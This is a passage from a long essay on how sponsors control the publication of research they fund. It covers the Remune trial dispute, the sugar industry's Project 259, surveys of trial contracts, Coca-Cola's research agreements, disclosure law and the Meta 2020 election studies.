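*In Re Immune Response Securities Litigation* (Jones, 2005), a court order in a later shareholder lawsuit, describes both methods. The judge had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, so the order is not a finding of fact. According to the shareholders, Lagakos averaged all of each group's readings, as he had for the whole trial, and found no significant difference. The company compared the groups visit by visit and reported significantly less virus in the Remune group at weeks 36, 48, 60, 84, 96 and 120.

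Tests every 12 weeks for 120 weeks allow about ten such comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Six false positives would be very unlikely if the comparisons were independent, but the same patients gave blood at every visit, so a chance difference between two groups of roughly 125 people could easily last for months. Researchers choose their method in advance to avoid being misled by such patterns, and UCSF said that the company's method was not in the protocol. The company also weakened its case in a July 1999 filing to financial regulators, where it acknowledged that the monitoring board had found no significant difference in viral load among 435 patients who had started the trial with low levels of virus.

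Some outsiders still wanted to see the figure. Alexandra Levine, of the University of Southern California, asked Morton why readers should not have full access to the data. Kahn could have printed the company's analysis and explained what he thought was wrong with it. That might have settled the summer 2000 argument, though the company had demanded control over the whole paper in January.

James (2000), in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*, made the more serious criticism that the trial's main result was inconclusive because new antiretroviral drugs had made AIDS much rarer among the patients. The planners had expected 6% of them to progress each year, but only 0.73% did by the original definition. James asked whether a sponsor might have a legitimate interest in stopping the public from concluding that its drug did not work.

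A rough calculation partly supports James. With 53 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for Remune's effect runs from about a 32% reduction in the rate of progression to a 46% increase. The trial therefore made a large benefit unlikely but could not exclude a moderate one. The paper's wording, that the trial had "failed to demonstrate" an effect, allowed for this. The company could have made his point in a published reply without controlling anyone's data.

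### The arbitration

Kahn's team sent the company a draft on 4 July 2000, received its comments on 8 August and sent back a revision that adopted some of them. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication. It demanded between $7 million and $10 million for the harm it expected the findings to cause. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), it also wanted the arbitrators to bar Kahn from using the data in future. JAMA published the paper on 1 November anyway, and the company's shares fell 24% that day.

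Immune Response argued that the research agreement gave the researchers access only to data from UCSF's own site, and that data from the other sites were confidential. On that reading, Kahn's right to publish would have covered only one of the 77 sites. The university's lawyer, Christopher Patti, replied that the research agreement, the protocol and the site agreement clearly gave the study team the right to publish the study's results. His reading seems more natural, because a national study chair would have had little purpose if he could report only on his own hospital's patients.

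The University of California had refused to defend Betty Dong's team over the Synthroid paper five years earlier, but this time it backed its researcher and filed a counterclaim for the complete data. BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001) reported that the company withdrew its demand for money in September 2001. By then the company had announced the publication of its own analysis of the subset, with Turner as principal author, so readers could compare the two analyses. Its partner Agouron had also stopped funding Remune, saying there was no convincing evidence that the drug helped patients.

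While the company and Kahn were arguing over the data, other researchers began a publicly funded trial, known as A-5057, to test whether Remune could help control the virus for longer. They suspended enrolment in June 2000, within weeks of the trial's announcement. i-Base's *NIH suspends enrolment in Remune study* attributes the decision to viral-load data from Kahn's trial, which made the investigators doubt that the new trial was large enough to give a useful answer. The shareholders alleged that Immune Response had tried to keep the earlier results from the new trial's sponsor. If so, withholding the data exposed patients to a trial that the investigators would have designed differently had they seen those results.

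Kahn's team could publish because the monitoring board had already received most of the data through Lagakos. If only the company had held the data, the team would have had the right to publish but almost no data to report. The team also fought hard to publish, whereas the science policy analyst Sheldon Krimsky told Morton that investigators more typically compromise to avoid legal action or the loss of future funding.

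### Project 259

*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) is the source for the sugar study and draws on the industry's internal documents. In the 1960s, some research suggested that sugar raised blood fats more than starch did. The industry-funded Sugar Research Foundation wanted to know whether gut bacteria explained the difference. Between June 1968 and September 1970, it gave W.F.R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 to find out.

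Pover used rats that had been raised in sterile isolators and had no gut bacteria. He planned to feed them a high-sugar diet and measure their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. He would then expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides rose, bacteria were probably responsible.

In August 1970 Pover told the foundation that triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on sugar. Their levels did not overlap with those of rats on a basic diet. He had not yet tried the starch diet or exposed the rats to bacteria, and the bacterial test would take about 18 weeks.

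In an earlier experiment, urine from rats on the basic diet had unexpectedly contained more of a substance that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than urine from rats on sugar. Other researchers had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. An internal report called the result one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch.

Neither result came close to showing that sugar harms people. Pover measured an enzyme inhibitor and did not look for tumours. Also, the basic diet was a mixture of cereal, soya, fish and yeast, so something other than its starch might have caused the difference. The bacterial experiment was more promising, but the foundation's money ran out before he could finish it.

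On 10 September 1970 John Hickson, the foundation's vice president of research, reviewed its projects for industry executives and rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". After supporting the project for 27 months, the foundation declined to pay for the last 12 weeks, which would have cost about $3,000 at the project's average rate of spending. Pover hoped to find money elsewhere. Kearns and colleagues found no published results, and they describe no contract term that would have stopped him from publishing.

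### What the documents show about motive

The documents show that the foundation knew Pover's early results, how much more time he needed and that he had no other funder. Kearns and colleagues consider it plausible that the foundation expected its decision to prevent both completion of the study and publication of damaging results. The foundation had a commercial reason to want this, because American law required regulators to remove any food that caused cancer in animals from their list of foods generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 they had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours.

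According to the paper, Pover may then have failed to find money in time, or may have finished the work and been unable to publish it. The title of UCSF's press release, *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017), makes a stronger claim than the documents support.

The Sugar Association, the American industry's trade body, replied that it had checked its archives and found three reasons why the study ended, none connected with the findings. The study was badly delayed, it was over budget as a result, and the delay overlapped with the foundation's reorganisation into an international body. The association added that there had been plans to continue the work, and complained that the paper's authors had never contacted it.

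The documents support part of this reply. Pover's equipment had arrived late, the foundation had already extended his funding once, and Hickson's review was part of the reorganisation. But the foundation had taken its new name in July 1968, a month after the funding began, so the name change does little to explain a refusal more than two years later. The budget is a better explanation, since sponsors can lose patience with late projects. Even so, it is odd that the foundation paid for 27 months of work and then refused to fund the last three, just after Pover had reported a strong result.

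The timing also makes it less likely that the foundation stopped the study to hide a link with cancer. Its representatives had learned of the urine result by September 1969, when the original funding was due to end, yet it funded the study for another year. The triglyceride result is a more plausible motive, because Pover reported it only weeks before Hickson's verdict.

Hickson's "nil" could mean that the science was poor or that the industry had no use for it. His review was supposed to judge whether projects had produced useful and significant information for the industry, which favours the second meaning. A sponsor that applies this test will tend to drop unwelcome studies even if nobody sets out to hide anything. Proof of motive may therefore matter less than it seems, since the public loses the results either way.

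Stopping a study is also harder for outsiders to challenge than withholding its data. Kahn could tell journalists exactly what Immune Response was keeping from him, but nobody could say what the last 12 weeks of Pover's study would have found. The dispute over Pover's funding became public only in 2017. An unrestricted right to publish would have left him with an unfinished experiment, much like Olivieri after Apotex closed her trials.

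Who decides to stop a study also matters. An independent board ended the Remune trial early because of what the data showed, so doctors could learn something about the drug from the decision itself. In Birmingham the sponsor alone decided to stop, and Coca-Cola later wrote that power into some of its research agreements with universities.

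## What sponsored-research contracts say, and what reforms changed

The disputes over Synthroid, deferiprone and Remune became public because researchers fought back, so they cannot show how often researchers sign similar terms and comply. Between 2002 and 2021, several teams tried to measure this, first by asking American medical schools about their contracts and later by reading the documents that companies had filed with ethics committees in Europe and Canada. They found that companies usually kept some control over publication and that the published papers rarely mentioned it.

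### What medical schools agreed to

In autumn 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose guidelines more than 500 journals used, set out the freedoms that researchers should have in company-funded trials. Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University then surveyed 108 American medical schools on how far their contracts complied. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* reports the results as medians across the schools. Only 1% of agreements gave authors access to all the data from a multi-centre trial, which pools patients from many hospitals. About 40% dealt with editorial control of the trial's joint paper, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication.

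Most agreements did give a school the data from its own patients. Robert Califf, the study's senior author, thought this inadequate, because one hospital almost never enrols enough patients for a statistically significant result. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE*, a review of the editors' campaign, quotes a warning about the same gap from Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who called the sponsor's strategy "divide and conquer". Each group can analyse its own patients, but none can analyse the whole trial. Immune Response similarly claimed that James Kahn had a right only to his own site's data.

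The survey began within weeks of the new guidelines, so it measured a baseline rather than their effect. It also relied on officials' descriptions of contracts that the Duke team did not read. California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* quotes Schulman as saying institutions felt "almost powerless in these contracts".

In 2004 Michelle Mello and colleagues asked schools which contract terms they would approve. Of the 107 participating schools, about 85% said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, reported that most institutions no longer let companies suppress negative results, though many still let them influence publication in other ways. By then most schools would apparently have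 rejected the clause that Betty Dong signed in 1988. But the other 15% is about 16 schools, and a company choosing hospitals for a trial can favour the more accommodating ones.

### What the trial protocols said

An ethics committee must approve a trial's protocol before the trial starts. The protocol often includes the publication terms, so it is better evidence of those terms than an official's recollection. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues, in Copenhagen and Oxford, read 44 protocols for industry-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and 44 more from 2004. They used Danish documents because they could not get British ones (Gornall 2009, *Industry attack on academics*).

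Of the 44 older protocols, 40 restricted publication, as did 41 of the 44 newer ones. According to a blog post about the study, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), half of the older protocols had stronger restrictions, under which the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. By 2004 the share was 61%. The difference is five trials, too few to show that terms had become stricter.

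Gornall reports that a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. A separate team later found similar contract terms in other countries.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols for trials with some industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86%), the company could at least review papers before publication, and in some it could reject them. The researchers had planned to count vetoes separately from rights of review, but they merged the two because the wording was so ambiguous, which presumably also made it hard for investigators to tell what they had signed.

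For the most recent sample, also Danish, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials approved between October 2012 and March 2013. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* reports that 30 of the trials restricted publication. In all 30 the sponsor could review papers in advance, and in 21 it could delay them. In 13 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which gave the sponsor control over the text. The sponsor could also stop 23 of the 42 trials for any reason.

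Trials that companies ran themselves are the easiest to compare across the studies.

| Where and when committees approved the trials | Company-run trials examined | Trials that restricted publication |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 417 that mentioned an agreement | 383 (92%) |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 32 | 29 (91%) |

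The rate hardly changed in almost 20 years. However, the figures count a harmless right to comment the same as a veto, so they cannot show whether the typical restriction became milder. They are also consistent with Mello's finding that most schools would refuse a veto, since many of those schools might accept advance review.

Kasenda and colleagues found journal articles for 61% of the trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or reject papers, and for 72% of those whose protocols left investigators free to publish. Only 39 trials were in the second group, so the gap could easily have arisen by chance and doesn't show that the restrictions kept results from being published. The researchers did not ask investigators whether a company had ever used its rights.

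### How a restriction disappears from the published paper

A paper can omit the sponsor's rights without containing a false statement. The protocol goes to an ethics committee, whose files outsiders can seldom read, and the journal may receive only the manuscript. If a company with a veto reads the draft and consents to publication, the authors may feel they have nothing to report. The paper names the company as funder and lists the authors' financial ties, but does not mention that the company could have blocked publication.

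Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 trial protocols with the papers that followed. In 240 of these trials, the company had a right to review or reject papers. Of the resulting papers, 177 did not mention any agreement, 45 acknowledged the company's right, and 18 included a statement suggesting that the authors had been free to publish as they wished.

Only 25 of the 268 papers suggested that the authors had been free of constraints, and the protocol contradicted that statement in 18 of them. Those 18 papers are the most worrying. Some of their statements may still have been true, because a later contract can replace the terms in a protocol and the team could not see separate contracts, but readers could not tell which ones were.

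A company can also influence a paper by having its employees co-author it. Two-thirds of the trial reports the team found had at least one company employee among the authors, as did 14 of the 37 papers that suggested unrestricted publication rights. A company whose staff help write a paper has less need for a clause that lets it demand changes.

Patients were told even less than readers about the restrictions on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found no mention of them in the information given to people deciding whether to join the 30 trials with restrictions. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, so they might want to know that a company can delay the results. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish examples of the clauses.

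### Coca-Cola's research agreements

Companies outside medicine don't have to file their contracts with an ethics committee, so the evidence is thinner. The best of it concerns Coca-Cola, which said it had no right to prevent publication of the health research it had funded since 2010. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) compared this claim with the company's contracts. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which Ruskin co-directs, had sent 129 public-records requests to universities and other public bodies. The 87,013 pages it received included five research agreements with universities in Louisiana, South Carolina, Washington state and Toronto.

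The agreements largely supported Coca-Cola's claim about finished papers. Several let the company comment on drafts but left researchers free to ignore its suggestions. The South Carolina agreement allowed a delay of up to 120 days to protect patents and other proprietary interests, and let the company remove only confidential information. But confidential information included the study's protocol, so the company could arguably have objected to a full description of the methods.

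The termination clauses gave Coca-Cola more power. In South Carolina, it could end the agreement with 15 days' notice and no explanation. If it ended a Louisiana contract for a study of drinks during exercise, the researchers would have had to stop at once and hand over all data and unfinished work. The Louisiana contract also required the company's written approval for any paper published before the final report, although it said that Coca-Cola would not be approving the content. A company that disliked the early results could have stopped the study and taken the data without ever vetoing a paper.

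Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola did this. The company did drop a healthy-living programme at the University of South Carolina after months without contact, but nothing linked the decision to unfavourable findings. Researchers on one of the Louisiana projects, a study of childhood obesity in several countries, wrote in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* that Coca-Cola had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and that the quarterly updates covered practical matters such as recruitment. They also published their design and methods and appointed an outside advisory board. Five contracts are too few to show how the company usually behaved, and universities may have withheld others.

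The correspondence also shows that a researcher can get a clause removed. John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto objected to wording that would have let Coca-Cola "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the work, pointing out that the company called the money an unrestricted grant. Coca-Cola agreed to replace the wording with a promise by both sides to consult each other in good faith. In South Carolina, by contrast, a published paper described its funding as unrestricted, but the university official who oversaw such agreements wrote privately that it was not.

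Steele and colleagues recommend that journals publish the research agreement alongside the paper and that companies list the studies they terminate. The list matters more for unwelcome findings, because a terminated study may never produce a paper, and then its agreement would not be published either. *Guidelines and recommendations for ensuring Good Epidemiological Practice (GEP)*, a German guideline for research on patterns of disease, goes further and states that a sponsor may not end a project early without serious objective reasons. If refusing an extension counts as ending a project, the sugar foundation would have had to justify its refusal to pay for the last weeks of Project 259 under that rule.

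### Rules for journals and ethics committees

The ICMJE's 2001 guidelines had three main provisions on sponsors. Authors reporting a multi-centre trial should have access to all of its data, and they or an independent committee should control the decision to publish. Investigators should take a full part in designing and running the trial. The ICMJE's editors have no authority over contracts, but they can decline to consider a paper if the sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish.

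This threat works best before a trial begins, because the company has to agree the contract without knowing the result. The company wants any favourable result to appear in a leading journal, where publication will help sell the drug, so a university can argue that a veto would put that paper at risk. The threat is useless once the results are known to be bad. A company that wants to bury a finding won't mind if a journal refuses to print it, and the editors may never hear of a paper the company has blocked.

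The rule is also weaker than it first appears, because it only advises authors, who are the weaker party in the negotiation. In the 2015 wording quoted by Kasenda and colleagues, authors "should avoid" agreements that interfere with their access to data or their freedom to publish. About a quarter of the papers in the Swiss, German and Canadian sample mentioned publication terms, and none of those from the older Danish trials did, so some authors had become more open. But the two samples come from different countries, and the editors' guidelines may not explain the difference.

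The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for research on people, is stricter. The version that Paludan-Müller and colleagues quote requires researchers to make their results public, including negative and inconclusive ones, and says sponsors have ethical obligations over publication too. Ethics committees could enforce this by rejecting protocols that allow a company to suppress results, but the Danish committees approved all 30 of the restricted trials in the 2021 study. Committees may see their job as protecting patients from physical harm, and so overlook clauses that take effect after patients have finished the trial.

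### Registration and the 2007 law

Journal editors had more success with registration, which requires researchers to enter a trial in a public database before the first patient joins. According to COGR, an association of American research universities, editors refuse to publish the results of unregistered trials. Registration prevents a sponsor that withholds results from pretending the trial never took place, and doctors who see a completed trial on the register without results can at least ask why.

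In 2007, the US Congress added a legal requirement, through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, that summary results of certain trials be posted on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not a journal publishes them (Zarin 2011). The law covers trials of drugs, devices and biological products after the earliest phase of testing (COGR). Results are normally due within a year of the primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. Violators risk fines of up to $10,000 a day, and institutions can lose federal research grants (COGR).

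The duty to report results usually falls on the sponsor. A sponsor can pass it to the principal investigator only if that person controls the data and has the right to publish the results, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. If the investigator has signed away the right to publish, the duty therefore stays with the sponsor.

Compliance has been poor. Patel (2021) reported that sponsors filed results on time for fewer than half of all trials and never filed them for nearly a third. He blamed weak enforcement and compared sponsors' choices to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by keeping its own results secret while its competitors reveal theirs. A year's delay could bring up to $3.65 million in fines, but regulators rarely impose them, so they have little influence on a company with a failing drug.

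Since September 2008, the same law has also required sponsors to disclose on ClinicalTrials.gov any agreement that restricts the principal investigator's freedom to discuss or publish the results. The form has separate categories for delays of up to 60 days, delays of 60 to 180 days, and other restrictions. The two delay categories are only for agreements that give the sponsor no control over content.

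Williams, Tse and Zarin (2009) classified the early entries. Of 513 studies whose investigators did not work for the sponsor, 415 (81%) had a restriction. Only 35 of those restrictions were simple delays of 60 days or less. In 59 studies, the investigator could not disclose the results at all.

If a developer had to make an equivalent declaration about an outside assessment, readers would have the information they most need to interpret an assessor's silence. However, the field does not prohibit anything, and it depends on sponsors to describe their own contracts accurately. It also appears with a trial's results, so it does not help when a company never files them.

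### Why sponsors restrict publication by single sites

In 153 of the 415 studies that declared a restriction on ClinicalTrials.gov, investigators could not publish until the combined results from all sites had appeared. Sponsors can defend this restriction most easily, and many independent researchers agree with them. Califf, who wanted investigators to have all of a trial's data, said that publishing one site's results from a larger trial was "not sound scientific practice".

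Suppose, for example, that 40 hospitals each treat 20 patients, giving half of them a drug and half a placebo. Patients have a 60% chance of recovering on the drug and a 45% chance on the placebo. Combined data from all 800 patients would almost certainly reveal the difference. A single hospital would have only about one chance in ten of finding a statistically significant benefit, and at roughly one hospital in five, more patients would recover on the placebo than on the drug. If every hospital published separately, doctors would read contradictory papers about a drug that works. The hospitals with the most surprising results would also be the most eager to publish first.

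Kasenda and colleagues accept this argument, but only until the trial's main results are out. They would allow a delay for a patent application on the same basis, but they reject general confidentiality as a reason for delay. The argument justifies making sites wait for the joint paper, but the wait needs a deadline in case that paper never appears. Of the 153 agreements, 88 set one, most often 12 months after the end of the study. Under the other 65, a sponsor could have permanently stopped every site from publishing by never releasing the combined results.

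A rule of this kind fits a drug trial better than most other commissioned studies, because there is no joint paper to wait for when a single team studies a product.

### Standard review periods

Universities have tried to settle most of these questions in advance through standard terms. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) found that most American and Canadian research universities had written policies on delaying publication. These usually allowed delays of less than six months, and only so that the sponsor could protect its confidential information or apply for a patent. In 2012 the Canadian Association of University Teachers proposed a strict limit of 60 days. Coca-Cola's 120 days in South Carolina exceeded both that limit and the 90 days in total that the University of California allowed in Dong's time, but it was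 not unusual.

A fixed period is useful because it ends whether or not the two sides agree, and the researcher can then submit the paper without asking permission. It is also easy to check, because a university administrator who doesn't understand the research can still see whether a contract sets a 60-day limit.

Britain's model contracts, the Lambert agreements, include an option that lets a sponsor control publication if it pays the full economic cost of the project. This seems reasonable for an engineering problem that interests only one company. It would be a bad arrangement for a product safety study, because the people who most need the result are not parties to the contract. Kneller and colleagues suggest the British option as a possible model for other countries, but their evidence comes from interviews with 90 companies about their dealings with universities, and those companies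 had no reason to speak for patients.

Surveys of scientists suggest that standard terms may have helped. In an early survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28%, or nearly 6% of the whole sample, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. In a 2006 survey, the figure was 5% among scientists with industry funding and 1% among the rest, so the overall rate had probably fallen. Respondents to both surveys had to admit to something embarrassing, and the first survey deliberately included scientists who had censored themselves, which contracts cannot prevent.

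### Whether the restrictions have declined

The evidence from the 2020s does not settle whether companies now restrict publication less often. The 2021 Danish study examined protocols from 2012 and 2013, and its authors warn that practice may have changed since. Patel found that nearly a third of trials never reported results, while Kasenda and colleagues could find no full journal article for 40% of trials. Patel's slightly lower figure does not establish an improvement, because it is based on entries in a public register rather than papers and covers different trials.

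Companies are still commonly involved in important trials. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Of these, 68% had company funding, 59% had authors from industry, and 47% had industry analysts working on the data.

Some research teams now publish their protocols in journals, which at least makes the terms visible. *UV light-mediated corneal crosslinking as (lymph)angioregressive pretreatment to promote graft survival* describes a trial, registered in May 2023, of a treatment to improve the survival of corneal transplants. The sponsor must approve any publication of the results but promises not to withhold publication "for non-scientific reasons". That excludes commercial motives in principle, but the sponsor still decides whether its reasons are scientific, and Boots described all its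 objections to Dong's paper as scientific or ethical. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, the protocol for a trial of donated disc tissue for back pain, is stricter. The sponsor owns the data and may publish "in its sole discretion", while the investigators need its written consent.

Three or four protocols are too few to show how common such terms are, but one illustrates the difference between a duty to report results and an investigator's right to interpret them. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)* is the protocol for a trial of a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The sponsor promises to disclose the results whatever they are and to comply with all publication requirements. But it owns all the data, and the investigators may not publish or present any of the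 results without its written agreement.

If the sponsor keeps its promise, the public will learn how the patients fared. A summary of results can show that two groups did equally well on the main measure, which protects against the kind of concealment that Boots achieved. But the doctors who treated the patients may disagree with the sponsor about which side effects matter, whether the measure was sensible, or whether the drug is worth taking. Apotex and Olivieri, for example, disagreed about liver-iron figures that they both had. Under this protocol, only the sponsor could publish its interpretation without asking permission.

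## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies: publication guaranteed in advance

In 2020 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) joined outside academics in studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. It agreed beforehand that it could not block their results, giving up the control over publication that most drug companies keep. No public evidence suggests that it broke this agreement. But Meta still held the data and could change its platforms during the experiments, and most of the later criticism concerns those two powers.

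### The terms of the collaboration

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. Iyer (2023) writes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they chose 15 more researchers. All of them already had links to Social Science One, an earlier Facebook project with academics, so a critic could say the company had vetted them in advance.

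Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Their independence also limited their access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team refused to do this, so they never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They could read the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran an analysis. They received data on all American users only as totals and averages, which UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) explained as a way to protect privacy.

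Meta and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's later papers, explains that Meta also wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, and that the academics reviewed and approved it. Meta researchers and academics then worked on the analysis.

The academics had much better contract terms than researchers in most drug trials. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the analysis and the text. The team registered the plan publicly before the data became available. Meta's researchers were co-authors and commented on drafts, but the company had no right of approval.

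Meta could still refuse a request that threatened users' privacy or would break a law or legal agreement. These grounds resemble the ones that justify a redaction right, but Meta could use them before an analysis took place, when a refusal would leave no visible gap in the published paper.

The two sides also agreed to keep the findings from Meta's executives until a few weeks before publication, and the academics agreed not to present them at conferences. When the work took longer than planned, the two sides relaxed both rules. A lead author could present results once Meta's privacy staff had checked the slides, and Meta's researchers could share results inside the company.

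### An experiment on like-minded content

Nyhan and colleagues tested the common belief that Facebook polarises people because it mostly shows them content from their own political side. They used a Facebook program that predicts each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by the predicted politics of their audiences. For the median American user, 50.4% of the content they saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% came from sources on the other side.

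The experiment covered 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta moved like-minded content lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The average user in that group saw 92 like-minded items out of 255 a day, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group. Surveys before and after the election measured participants' attitudes.

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight registered outcomes, which included hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a small shift relative to the ordinary differences between people. Content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% of treated users' views to 0.55%, but these users were more likely to engage with the like-minded content they did see.

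The researchers cautioned that a three-month experiment during a heated election could not show the effect of using Facebook for years, and that reducing like-minded content might do less good than increasing it would do harm. However large the sample, an experiment on some users' feeds also cannot show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed, because politicians and publishers would then adapt what they post.

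A companion experiment replaced Meta's algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that people moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

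Meta had little reason to suppress either paper, so they are weak evidence that the guarantee would have held for a damaging one. The guarantee still gave readers less reason to suspect that unflattering papers had gone unpublished.

### The rapporteur's verdict

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and could read emails, drafts, governing documents and the journals' reviews. He published his conclusions in *Science* alongside the first papers and explained them to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the project "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for others.

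Part of his objection was that Meta limited which questions the academics could ask. Some of them wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation and test them on users, but Meta refused. The experiments therefore tested only simple changes, such as reordering the feed or deactivating an account, and could not show whether Meta could have built something better. This ruled out a finding that Facebook had an effective remedy and was not using it, which would have been far more awkward for the company.

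The academics' limited knowledge of Meta's systems was a subtler problem. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything else. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, an academic said it was a pity they had not had network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used it, and explained that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data.

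Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He saw Meta's staff readily offer suggestions about method, and suspected them of holding back only on access to data. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Wagner and several researchers said Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can only request data they know about.

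Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and appeal to leading journals, and the academics agreed. But this order meant that the first headlines suggested Facebook had not done much harm. Wagner pointed out that the team could have begun with a broad study of how information spread on Facebook, whose lead author was an assistant professor who needed the publication for tenure.

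The order mattered more because Meta was free to publicise its own interpretation. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the studies added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation, though few serious researchers had ever blamed social media alone. Wagner thought that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and *Science* objected to them too. Meta wanted to release the statement before the papers, but waited after Stroud and Tucker strongly objected. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the academics were fully independent and unpaid, which made the company's favourable reading more persuasive. The academics had hired their own publicists and kept Meta's out of their discussions, but no term in the agreement could stop a sponsor from exaggerating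 a result.

These problems extend beyond Meta. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Work with such ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform-scale features. This correlation doesn't show that the ties changed what researchers studied, since companies may prefer to work with people who already study other things. The election papers, by contrast, disclosed their ties.

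### Changes to the feed during the experiment

The most serious scientific criticism came in 2024. After the November 2020 election, Meta had made temporary changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes during the chronological-feed experiment, none of which Guess and colleagues had reported in their paper.

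The changes affected the control group, which had Facebook's normal ranked feed, partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Part of that difference may have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew, but a reader could easily conclude from it that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

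To estimate how large that part might be, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined. They conceded that this figure could not be applied directly to the experiment, because the dates only partly overlapped and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

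A rough calculation indicates the possible distortion. Suppose the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the share of untrustworthy content would have been about 32% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, instead of 41% lower.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not tell from this that the system had changed during the study. Their finding on attitudes looks safer. If the measures widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds, attitudes did not change even under a stronger test, unless some other effect of the chronological feed offset the effect of the wider gap.

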